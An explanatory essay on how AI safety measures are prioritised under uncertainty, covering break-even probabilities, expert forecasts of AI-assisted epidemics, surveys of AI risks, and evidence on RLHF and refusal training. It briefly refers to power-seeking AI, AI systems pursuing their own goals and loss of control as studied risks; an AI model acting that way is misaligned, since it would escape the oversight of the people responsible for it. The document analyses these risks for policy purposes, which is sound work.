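# How AI safety measures are prioritised under uncertainty, and which pay off whatever the risk

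## What does it mean for a safety measure to pay off whatever the risk?

Prioritising AI safety measures means choosing which ones to fund first, since nobody can pay for all of them. AI companies, the regulators who supervise them, and the governments and foundations that fund research all make this choice. A *safety measure* is any step meant to lower the chance or size of harm from AI, such as a training method or a law that requires companies to report incidents. The harms range from an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on a computer largely by itself) wiping a company's files to an epidemic from an engineered virus, or AI systems that people can no longer control.

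Suppose a safety team has $20 million for the coming year and more proposals than it can fund. The standard approach is to ask how likely the harm is, how much of it each proposal would prevent, and whether that is worth the price. Answering the first question requires a *risk estimate*, which is a stated probability, or range of probabilities, that a given harm occurs in a given period. For the gravest harms, informed people give estimates that differ by factors of ten, a hundred or more. A precaution that looks well worth its price at a probability of 10% can look like a waste of money at 0.01%.

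This kind of disagreement is called *deep uncertainty*, meaning that the parties cannot agree on the probabilities, the model of the problem or the value of the outcomes. Climate researchers have long worked with it, and *The Use of Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty in the IPCC* describes methods and tools for making decisions under it. AI arguably involves all three kinds of disagreement. In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasters have neither comparable past events nor precise models to work from, and that nobody knows even the direction of some policies' effects. They also argue that the weight a person gives to human extinction depends on moral views others may not share.

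Decision-makers can justify some safety measures without settling how likely a disaster is. Testing whether an AI agent stays within its instructions might prevent a disaster one day, but it also helps give customers an agent they can rely on this year. If that reliability alone justifies the cost of the test, people who disagree about the risk of disaster can still agree to run it.

### The net value of a measure

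Five quantities are enough to state the idea exactly:

**Net value = B − C + p·e·L**

B is the *co-benefit*, a gain from the measure other than reducing the harm it targets, such as a more reliable product. C is the cost, including the value of the best alternative use of the money. The harm has probability p over the period in question and causes a loss L if it happens. The measure removes a share e of the risk, so the loss it prevents on average is p·e·L. This is ordinary cost-benefit analysis, with the co-benefit counted separately because it does not depend on the feared harm.

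C has to include the performance and time lost to a safety measure, as well as the money spent on it. A measure can make a model slower, delay its release, or cause it to refuse harmless requests. These losses and the spending together are the measure's *safety tax* (many writers say "alignment tax").

Setting the net value to zero and solving for p gives the *break-even probability*, the probability of harm above which a measure is worth its cost:

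**p\* = (C − B) / (e·L)**

To judge a measure using p\*, people only need to agree on whether the risk is above p\*, even if they disagree about how large it is. If a measure breaks even at a risk of 0.1%, two people who put the risk at 1% and 20% should both conclude that it pays off.

Suppose that the harm would cost $100 billion and that either of two invented measures, taken alone, would remove 5% of the risk, so that e·L is $5 billion. Testing that agents stay within their instructions costs $20 million and has co-benefits of $30 million. Incident reporting, under which companies tell a regulator when their systems misbehave, costs $5 million and has co-benefits of $2 million. The co-benefits of testing exceed its cost by $10 million, so it pays at any p. The co-benefits of incident reporting are $3 million less than its cost, so it pays only if p is above p\*, which is $3 million divided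 by $5 billion, or 0.06%.

| Probability of the harm | Net value of testing | Net value of incident reporting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +$10m | −$3m |
| 0.01% | +$10.5m | −$2.5m |
| 0.06% | +$13m | 0 |
| 1% | +$60m | +$47m |
| 10% | +$510m | +$497m |

On these figures, testing is a *no-regret measure* because its co-benefits cover its full cost and it does not raise the risk in any plausible scenario (a condition discussed below). Incident reporting is a *low-regret measure* because it costs only slightly more than its co-benefits are worth, so even a low risk estimate justifies it. Other measures have a large gap between C and B and make sense only to someone who takes the risk seriously. A company can put off that expense until the evidence is stronger, which is roughly the logic of a *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published policy that ties required safeguards to what its models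 can do.

The low-regret label depends heavily on the assumed size of the loss and effectiveness of the measure. The figure of 0.06% assumes a loss of $100 billion and a measure that removes 5% of the risk. If the loss is only $1 billion, p\* rises to 6%. If the loss is $100 billion but the measure removes only 0.5% of the risk, p\* is 0.6%. Someone who doubts the probability of a catastrophe may well also doubt its size and the measure's effectiveness, and lowering both estimates multiplies their effects on p\*. The case for the no-regret measure doesn't depend on any of these numbers, provided that e is not negative.

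C must reflect what the money could have earned in its best other use. If the money spent on testing would have brought in $35 million elsewhere, then C is $35 million rather than $20 million, the measure falls $5 million short of covering C, and its break-even probability is 0.1%. The same measure can therefore be no-regret for a company with no better use for its money but only low-regret for a company that has one.

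A no-regret measure also doesn't automatically take priority over other measures. Incident reporting is cheap, and its net value per dollar exceeds that of testing once p passes about 0.15%. The no-regret label establishes that a measure is worth having, but deciding the order in which to buy measures on a fixed budget is harder and requires explicit decision rules, which a later section applies to four measures together.

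### When a measure backfires

Even if a measure's co-benefits (B) cover its cost (C), it can still be a mistake, because e can be negative. Suppose that the agents pass their tests, and their reassured managers give them access to payment systems and customer records that nobody would have trusted them with before. If the wider access adds 1% to the risk, e·L is minus $1 billion. The net value of testing is then $10 million minus p times $1 billion, which is negative once p exceeds 1%. The break-even probability is now a maximum, so testing is a bad idea for anyone who thinks the danger is more likely than that, even though the co-benefits still cover the cost.

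An average can hide the possibility that a measure increases risk. With a 90% chance that testing removes 5% of the risk and a 10% chance that it adds 1%, the expected reduction is 4.4%, and the expected net value is positive at every p. A decision-maker who trusts those odds should go ahead. But people may dispute the odds, and no-regret measures were meant to avoid the need for a disputed probability. This is why a measure meets the definition only if it doesn't increase risk in any plausible scenario. Whether it qualifies then depends heavily on which scenarios count as plausible, and there is no formula for deciding that.

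This problem affects several well-known proposals. One is nonproliferation, which means limiting how many actors can obtain powerful AI, for example through licences or a ban on releasing models for anyone to download. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that such policies might help to contain a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). But they think the policies also concentrate the market in a few companies and leave everyone exposed to the same flaws, which makes matters worse if AI turns out to be a more ordinary technology. They see the reverse trade-off in promoting open models. For both policies, the sign of e depends on which picture of AI is right, even if B exceeds C.

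Slowing AI development raises the same difficulty. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delay could do net harm, either by producing a "hardware overhang", in which computing power piles up unused until a later advance exploits it all at once, or by leaving more time for danger from other technologies to accumulate. The same paper calls safety research "robustly positive" because it lowers the risk and is unlikely to backfire. That claim concerns only e, so it doesn't establish that the research is worth the resources it uses, and "unlikely" is weaker than the strict definition requires.

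### Where the idea comes from

The vocabulary comes from climate policy. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defined a no-regrets policy in the glossary of its 2001 *Working Group III* report on mitigation as one with net social benefits whether or not there is climate change. A cut in greenhouse gas emissions meets this definition if gains such as lower energy costs and cleaner local air equal or exceed its cost to society, without counting the benefit of avoided climate change. In the notation above, this is B ≥ C with the last term removed.

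The IPCC's test is based on "cost to society", so a measure can pass it and still lose money for whoever has to carry it out. In the reporting example, most of the $2 million of co-benefit might go to companies other than the one filing the report. The lessons from a shared record of AI incidents are similar to cleaner air, which is a *public good*. It benefits people whether or not they paid for it and therefore tends to attract too little money.

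In 2001 the IPCC's section on *Ancillary Benefits and Costs and Co-benefits and Costs* used "co-benefits" only for gains that policymakers had built into a policy from the start. It called gains that followed as side effects "ancillary benefits" and warned that these effects could also be negative. According to Alfredsson's *Co-Benefits of Climate Policy*, the IPCC has used "co-benefits" for both since 2018. This made the term simpler but perhaps easier to abuse, since a gain that an advocate discovers while defending a policy now has the same name as one that helped to motivate it. The glossary in the IPCC's *Annex I* (2022) defines a co-benefit as a positive effect that a measure aimed at one objective has on another, and calls a negative effect of this kind an "adverse side-effect". An adverse side-effect damages some other objective and so belongs in C, whereas a backfire worsens the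 harm that the measure was supposed to reduce.

Work on adaptation, which means preparing for a changed climate, shifted the focus from cutting emissions to living with uncertainty. In *Strategies to adapt to an uncertain climate change* (2009), the economist Stéphane Hallegatte argued that designers of infrastructure that has to last for decades cannot rely on a single climate model's output, and he saw good reasons to think that better information would not arrive soon. He advised building things that cope with many possible climates instead of optimising for one projection. The first of his five methods is no-regret strategies, which bring benefits even without climate change. The others are reversible and flexible options, safety margins in new investments, "soft" strategies such as long-term planning, and shorter decision horizons.

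In slides from the following year, Hallegatte (2010) counted better building norms and most disaster risk reduction as no-regret, and gave Copenhagen's drainage as an example of a low-cost safety margin. Extra drainage capacity does little if the heavier rain never comes, but it is cheap to add at the outset, which puts it close to low-regret in the sense used above. *Examples of 'no-regret', 'low-regret' and 'win-win' adaptation actions*, a ClimateXChange brief for the Scottish Government, defines no-regret actions as those that are cost-effective now and across a range of future climates, without hard trade-offs against other policy aims. It defines low-regret actions as relatively cheap ones that bring relatively large benefits under the climates that scientists predict. Under these adaptation definitions, unlike the 2001 glossary's, a measure must hold up across scenarios. In the slides,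 Hallegatte requires this only for "most" scenarios, which seems too lenient for a harm as large as the worst ones people fear from AI.

### How AI policy writers use it

The phrase "no regret" was in use in AI policy by March 2025. Jack Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, listed "no regret" actions in *What if the timelines are correct?*, an issue of his newsletter *Import AI*. These actions would be useful whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. His examples were independent testing organisations, government monitoring of AI's effects on the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and better security at AI companies. He contrasted them with "regretful" actions, which would look like mistakes if powerful AI turned out to be far off: security so strict that it makes work at the companies miserable, mandatory third-party testing before release, and loud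 public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI.

Security and testing appear on both of Clark's lists, in a mild form on the first and a severe form on the second. So it makes little sense to ask whether security as a whole is no-regret, because the first few million dollars may pay for themselves by preventing the theft of secrets, while the last few million may not. Clark's test is also looser than B ≥ C, since "useful on any timeline" doesn't account for cost. And someone who believes that faster AI progress is itself dangerous would give investment in chips a negative e.

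Most later uses are loose in the same way. In September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, brought about 80 people from government, industry and universities to the US Capitol to discuss artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people at most intellectual work). Its report, *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026), describes strong convergence on "no-regrets" actions, steps that improve preparedness, awareness and institutional capacity without requiring confident predictions. Its policy options include government capacity to test AI systems, war games, channels for companies to share information, and a coordination centre modelled on the National Counterterrorism Center. Several of these probably have some value even if AI turns out not to be dangerous, but the report doesn't claim that they would earn back their cost in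 that case, so "low-regret" would be a safer term. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness*, a page on the think tank's research into advanced AI, is closer to the strict sense because it raises the question of which investments would benefit society even if no new risk appears. Narayanan and Kapoor also list "no regret" policies, which belong in the discussion of regulators.

Many of these lists rely on *resilience*, the capacity of a society or system to absorb harm from any source and recover from it. It is a natural candidate because a hospital that can run without its computers is better off after a flood or an AI failure. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, goes further and argues that resilience can give firms and nations a competitive edge, because their long-run gain from AI is its benefit minus the losses from the incidents it causes. That edge is smaller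 when there are few incidents. Much of it also consists of avoided harm from AI, so an analyst who included it in both B and p·e·L would count it twice.

A related idea is to keep future options open. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, have so far concentrated on policies that "preserve optionality", prepare for a fast reaction or give the world better insight. Bullock (2026) argues for building the institutional capacity to regulate very advanced AI before anyone knows whether governments will need it. Such an option takes resources to maintain and may never be used, much like Copenhagen's drains, so it fits best among the low-regret measures.

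Clark instead worried that his no-regret list might be too short. He wrote that if powerful systems arrived at the end of 2026 or in 2027, those actions would "almost certainly not" be sufficient. He would then want more extreme actions, but those were the most likely to look foolish if he had the dates wrong.

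## How uncertain are estimates of AI risk?

Whether Clark's more extreme actions would look foolish depends on how likely the harm is, and published estimates range from a few thousandths of a percent to more than 20%. Some of that gap exists because the estimates concern different harms over different periods. For example, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (roughly, human extinction or something comparably final) from power-seeking AI at more than 10% by 2070, while the typical biosecurity expert puts the chance of a major human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year. Both estimates could be right. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that estimates can also rest on different assumptions about safeguards and recovery.

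The rest of the gap is real disagreement, because people who read the same question with the same definitions still give answers that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Two recent projects measured how large experts think the risk is and how far they think mitigation would reduce it, so they give a rough idea of both p and e in the formula for net value.

### Forecasts of an AI-assisted epidemic

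Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 *superforecasters* (generalists with strong records in forecasting tournaments) how likely it was that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. Their study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, came from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which collects predictions and looks for ways to improve them. LLMs, or large language models, are the technology behind chatbots.

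The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year. The researchers then described thirteen capabilities that AI models might gain and asked what the risk would be given each one. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting problems from virology experiments. Given that capability, the median expert's estimate rose to 1.5%, and the superforecasters gave similar answers.

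Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. FRI and SecureBio, a biosecurity group, then ran the test and found that OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025. Read literally, the experts' forecasts now implied a risk of 1.5%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* also reports how participants judged two safeguards. The first would require developers to keep the most advanced models proprietary and protect them against jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions). Under the second, the major economies would require companies that sell synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. If AI had enabled half of all non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% without the safeguards and 0.4% with both.

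The two safeguards together would therefore remove about two-thirds of the risk, and nearly nine-tenths of the part that AI had added. That e is far larger than the 5% in the previous section's invented examples. But the 0.4% estimate assumes both safeguards are in place. A government that can regulate its DNA suppliers but cannot stop a foreign developer from releasing a model for download shouldn't count on reducing the risk that far.

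Individual estimates vary widely around the median. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a later FRI survey of 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The question was almost the same, except that an event could now qualify by causing either 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%. A quarter of respondents said 0.005% or less and a quarter said 1% or more, so the middle half of the estimates spanned a factor of 200.

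This median was no higher than the first, which is odd because o3 had by then met a condition that the earlier panel had linked to a fivefold rise. These were different people answering a slightly different question, so nobody strictly contradicted themselves. Still, the mismatch is a reason for caution about forecasts of the form "if AI can do this, the risk will be that". A company or regulator that plans to tighten its safeguards when AI reaches a certain test result is relying on this kind of forecast.

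### What a laboratory trial changed

Biologists disagree about how much a novice can do in the laboratory with written advice, but unlike most disagreements in the field, this one can be tested by experiment. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Participants received goals but no protocols, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

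The main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks that together model making a virus from a known genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%).

The trial's result is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because it rests on only nine successes. It is statistically compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the data from all five tasks in the trial and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also had a higher completion rate at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. On the other hand, the models often supplied wrong DNA sequences, and both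 groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and a trial with better ones could produce a different result.

Parry's respondents predicted the results before they came out. Their median forecast was a 12% success rate without AI and 27% with it. Virologists were furthest off, predicting 30% and 40%, while superforecasters were closest, predicting 8% and 16%. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so this is at most weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more here than knowledge of viruses.

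Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, now knowing the experiment's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the range between the quartiles became notably narrower. The result may have caused this convergence, but respondents had also seen each other's forecasts, and people tend to move towards a group whether or not it is right.

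Respondents who predicted the trial well still disagreed about the epidemic. Among the 15 most accurate, the median estimate was 0.18%, and the middle half ran from 0.01% to 0.725%. These respondents should have roughly agreed if the disagreement came mainly from different views of novices' skills. Most of the dispute must therefore concern something the trial did not measure, perhaps how many people would want to cause an epidemic or what would stop them after the laboratory work.

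New evidence of this kind also changes people's estimates by less than those estimates differ from one another. Parry and colleagues asked respondents to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of participants succeeded with AI and 5% without. The median risk estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. If half the participants succeeded at the core tasks, it rose to 1.3%, about four times the initial estimate.

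### Twenty-four risks and 272 experts

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. The MIT-led team used the *Delphi method*, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, that it might cause in the five years to late 2030.

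They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further AI-specific mitigation. In this scenario, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. Under "pragmatic mitigations", organisations and governments make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". Expected severity was then lower for every risk, but the experts on average still gave all 24 at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five more than 10%: the first three in the table below, environmental harm (12%), and inequality and unemployment (11%).

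| Risk | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Mitigation lowers the estimated probability of these four risks by about 40% to 60%, with the largest proportional cut for competitive dynamics (developers or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems). Using these percentages as e for any particular measure would be a mistake, because Saeri and colleagues deliberately described the scenario in one sentence and accept that experts may have imagined different policies. They also stipulated that the efforts are cost-effective, but someone choosing between measures needs to find out whether they are.

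These probabilities look startlingly high beside FRI's. A 21.5% chance over five years is about 4.7% a year if the risk is constant, some 16 times the median expert's 0.3% for an epidemic. Much of the difference comes from the definition of catastrophe, which covered more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or intangible harms such as a total surveillance state. An expert who added up losses over the whole period could count a harm costing a little over $20 billion a year, even if nothing happened that most people would call a disaster. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of these risks already cause more damage than that every year. They also acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. The two numerical thresholds, for example, equate one death with $100,000 in losses.

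Stricter definitions produce much lower figures. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with thresholds such as 800 million deaths produced risk estimates between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030.

The sampling probably pushes the figures up too. Some experts nominated themselves through a public form. Of the 826 people whom the team invited through channels it could track, 163 completed the survey, and they were plausibly more worried than those who didn't. The experts rated only the risks in which they claimed expertise, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and people who specialise in a danger may have chosen it because it alarms them. About 79% of the experts came from Europe or North America, and only nine worked at a frontier AI company. The results are also means, which a minority of very high answers can pull upward, whereas FRI reported medians. These problems don't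 show that the true risk is low, but they make "18 of 24 risks" poor evidence that any one of them exceeds 10%. The team describes 10% as a reference level for comparison.

The experts also disagreed about what to worry about most. Each could pick three top concerns from the full list, and the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, received 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth by severity.

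The experts agreed far more about who is vulnerable and who is responsible. Across nearly all the risks, the median expert rated AI users and affected members of the public as highly or extremely vulnerable, and companies that supply computing power and data were rated among the least vulnerable. The experts assigned the most responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. "Responsibility" here combined who ought to act, who is able to act and who causes the harm, so a high rating doesn't settle who should pay. The ratings do show a problem for anyone setting priorities, because the developers best placed to take many safety measures would receive only part of the benefit.

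### Do these probabilities mean anything?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither a precise model nor a *reference class* (comparable past cases, like the house fires an insurer counts). If they are right, the forecasters' percentages are guesses that look more precise than they are.

Writers who take the danger seriously concede much of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) says that there is no standard method for calculating "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe from AI, and that each figure reflects its author's own assessment. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) adds that gathering evidence about whether powerful AI would kill everyone typically requires building powerful AI, which increases the risk if there is one.

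One reply is that some people are demonstrably good at forecasting. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses an earlier tournament as its "gold standard" for the risk of biological catastrophe. The tournament had 170 participants, half of them superforecasters and half subject experts. They made forecasts alone, then revised them while discussing the questions, first within their own group and then in mixed groups. The paper acknowledges that the two groups still disagreed substantially, but argues that the figures are probably the best available.

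Even the best available forecasts may be bad. Superforecasters earned their reputation on short-range questions, where forecasts can soon be checked against the outcome. In the two cases above where their forecasts could be checked, they expected expert-level virology troubleshooting about five years later than it arrived, and then overestimated the AI group's success in the laboratory threefold. They underestimated how advanced AI was in the first case and overestimated how useful it was in the second, so there is no consistent bias to correct.

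*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies differently, arguing that decision-makers rarely have better evidence. The engineers who warned against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 had no large statistical trials either. Doing nothing is also a choice, so refusing to name a probability doesn't avoid choosing. The paper then considers "Pascal's mugging", the worry that tiny probabilities of enormous harm could forbid almost anything. It answers that the probabilities people claim for AI disaster are very far from tiny. That won't persuade sceptics, because they reject those probabilities.

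A more modest defence is that numbers make disagreement easier to work with. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives percentages mainly because "significant risk" would communicate less and give critics less to dispute. Two people can agree that a risk is significant when one means 1% and the other means 40%.

The objection is a good reason not to rank two measures by expected values that differ by 20%, or to present a panel's average as if someone had measured it. It is weaker against comparing the risk with a break-even probability, where a rough estimate may be enough. Someone who declines a measure because the risk is too speculative is treating p as lower than p\*, which is also a claim about probability. But if the break-even probability falls in the middle of a range as wide as FRI's, the estimates can't settle whether to adopt the measure, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right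 to look for policies that don't depend on them.

### Building an estimate from its parts

Researchers can estimate the chance of a disaster by breaking it into steps and estimating each one, rather than asking experts for a single overall figure. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission successfully uses expert judgment to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. The parallel is imperfect because engineers can test a reactor's parts separately, but it shows that a lack of past disasters need not prevent researchers from estimating a risk.

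The most developed attempt comes from the research group SaferAI. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, object that developers' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do and never measure the risk itself. Their method starts with a specific scenario, estimates the harm without AI, and asks how that changes once a model can pass a given test. For cyberattacks the calculation is:

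**Expected annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success**

The researchers further divide an attack's chance of success by stage. Experts give a range for each quantity, and a computer repeatedly draws values from those ranges to produce a spread of possible losses instead of a single figure. People can notice when such a model is wrong. If it predicts ten times the damage and real losses stay flat, its builders know they have something to fix, whereas a forecast that risk will rise "significantly" is consistent with almost any outcome.

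*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of this kind, covering attacks from phishing to state espionage. In seven of them, the AI of autumn 2025 raised the expected loss. The team advises against using the exact numbers for decisions. Nine human experts supplied estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other scenarios, the estimates of AI's effect came from a language model prompted to play five different experts. Where the researchers could compare the two, the human experts' estimates implied much larger increases in total risk, in places by more than a factor of ten. In two scenarios, AI reduced the expected loss, which the researchers attribute partly to the simulated experts giving ranges that were too narrow.

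Breaking the risk into parts has shown where some of the disagreement lies, but it hasn't removed the uncertainty. The human experts' ranges grew more lopsided towards extreme losses as the assumed AI became more capable. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about the chance that each stage of an attack would succeed. A survey of criminal groups or insurance claims could narrow the estimates of those quantities, but another test of the AI model probably wouldn't.

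The approach suits cybercrime because attacks are frequent and leave some record, even if victims and attackers hide much of it. SaferAI intends the approach to extend to biological weapons and loss of control, where there are few or no past cases, but does not claim that it extends to diffuse harms like labour market disruption. The reference-class objection is therefore weakest for ransomware and strongest for extinction. Engineered epidemics fall in between, because researchers can at least test some of the steps.

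### Which measures change places

How much this uncertainty matters depends on the measure. The previous section used two invented measures, agent testing and incident reporting. A third invented measure, strict access controls on the most capable models, costs $200 million a year in spending and lost business, has no co-benefits, and removes half the risk. Suppose the harm still costs $100 billion and FRI's range for an epidemic applies to it.

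| Annual probability | Testing | Incident reporting | Strict access controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005% (lower quartile) | +$10.25m | −$2.75m | −$197.5m |
| 0.3% (median) | +$25m | +$12m | −$50m |
| 1% (upper quartile) | +$60m | +$47m | +$300m |
| 1.5% (if AI matches top virologists) | +$85m | +$72m | +$550m |

Testing is worth having in every row. Incident reporting breaks even at a risk of 0.06%, so the median forecaster would approve it and the most sceptical quarter would not. The access controls have the lowest total net value of the three at the median and the highest at the upper quartile, though per dollar spent they still trail the other two at 1%. The measures whose rank changes are the expensive ones that only reduce the risk, and their rank is the hardest to settle by asking experts. If the harm costs $1 trillion, however, the break-even probability of the access controls falls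 from 0.4% to 0.04%, and the median forecaster should want them too.

Measures that might backfire become less worthwhile as the estimated risk rises. In the earlier example of managers who trust tested agents too much, testing stops being worthwhile exactly at FRI's upper quartile, so the people most worried about the harm would have the most reason to oppose testing.

The MIT panel's figures would justify all three measures in the table, but they describe a much looser set of harms, and they could defensibly be combined with the $100 billion loss only for financial harms. Within FRI's range, the access controls are justified only if the risk is above 0.4%. Repeating the laboratory trial could directly affect that judgement, because the median respondent said that a fivefold advantage for the AI group would raise the risk from 0.3% to 0.7%.

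## Which safety measures have also improved AI products?

Strict access controls, the most expensive measure in that example, had no co-benefits. There is enough evidence on four real measures to check whether they also improved a product: training models on people's ratings of their answers, testing models for flattery, using separate AI models to block dangerous requests, and trying to keep agents within the tasks they have permission to do. Users have gained a great deal from some of these and almost nothing from others.

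### Training on human feedback

A language model first learns to predict the next word on web pages, which isn't the same as learning to do what a user asks. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was once asked in French for a story about a time-travelling frog. It produced three more story-writing exercises instead, presumably because exercises on web pages tend to come in lists.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) treated this as an alignment problem and corrected it in three steps. Forty contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked several answers to the same request, and a second model, the *reward model*, learned to predict their rankings. Finally, GPT-3 answered about 31,000 customer requests, while a training algorithm adjusted it to produce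 answers that the reward model scored highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, and OpenAI named the resulting models InstructGPT.

Raters preferred answers from an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of how to respond. Most of the raters had also provided rankings used to train InstructGPT, which could have biased the results in its favour, but contractors who had produced no training data had about the same preferences.

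Training the largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computing, which added about 1.6% to the 3,640 already used to train GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work for a machine that does a thousand trillion calculations a second.) Data collection and experimental runs added to the cost, but Ouyang and colleagues put the total at a fraction of GPT-3's cost. They concluded that, for their customers' requests, spending on alignment was more cost-effective than spending on larger models.

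OpenAI acted on that conclusion by making the InstructGPT models the default for businesses that built on its technology, according to its *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022). The company did all the measuring itself, but it also risked its own revenue on the result. The co-benefits seem to have far exceeded the cost, and recognising them didn't require believing in an AI catastrophe.

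The safety gain was more mixed. In tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only what is in the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language. Without that instruction it was about as toxic as GPT-3, and when the prompt asked for toxic language it was much more toxic. It did not significantly improve on GPT-3 in two tests of social bias.

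This pattern makes sense for a model that had learned to follow instructions, because some instructions are harmful. The researchers deliberately let it comply with harmful requests, and they warned that a more obedient model is easier to misuse. In the notation of the first section, *e* was positive for invented facts and possibly negative for deliberate abuse. So although the benefits of RLHF in this form exceeded its cost, it doesn't meet the strict definition of a no-regret measure.

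The small InstructGPT model that raters preferred in the famous comparison did slightly worse than a GPT-3 of the same size on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat falsehoods. The other InstructGPT models did better than GPT-3 models of their own sizes. Raters' preference for a model therefore did not always mean it was more truthful.

The training also had a safety tax, as InstructGPT initially scored lower than GPT-3 on tests of reading comprehension, choosing a plausible end to a passage, and translating French to English. The researchers reduced these losses by pairing each update towards the raters' preferences with one that kept the model good at predicting its original training text. Scores improved on every test and overtook GPT-3's on one, but still trailed on translation and two reading tests. A simpler remedy, penalising the model more heavily for drifting from its starting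 point, never fully restored the reading scores and lowered the reward model's ratings more.

Ouyang and colleagues were concerned about a drop of a few points on academic tests because an alignment technique that makes a model much worse at its job might not be adopted. Customers would have a reason to buy an unaligned model instead.

### The tax on reasoning models

Training models to refuse harmful requests differs from training them to follow instructions, and it has reduced their other abilities more. The clearest measurements come from *reasoning models*, which write out a long series of steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained an openly available reasoning model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried two sets of examples. In SafeChain, the model reasons at length before it refuses, and in DirectRefusal,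 it refuses after a short, fixed thought.

| Model | Average accuracy on three reasoning tests | Harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

Learning to reason had made the model far more likely to give harmful answers. Training with DirectRefusal nearly eliminated them, but left the model worse at reasoning than before its reasoning training. The DirectRefusal training took only 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips, so almost the only drawback was the lost performance.

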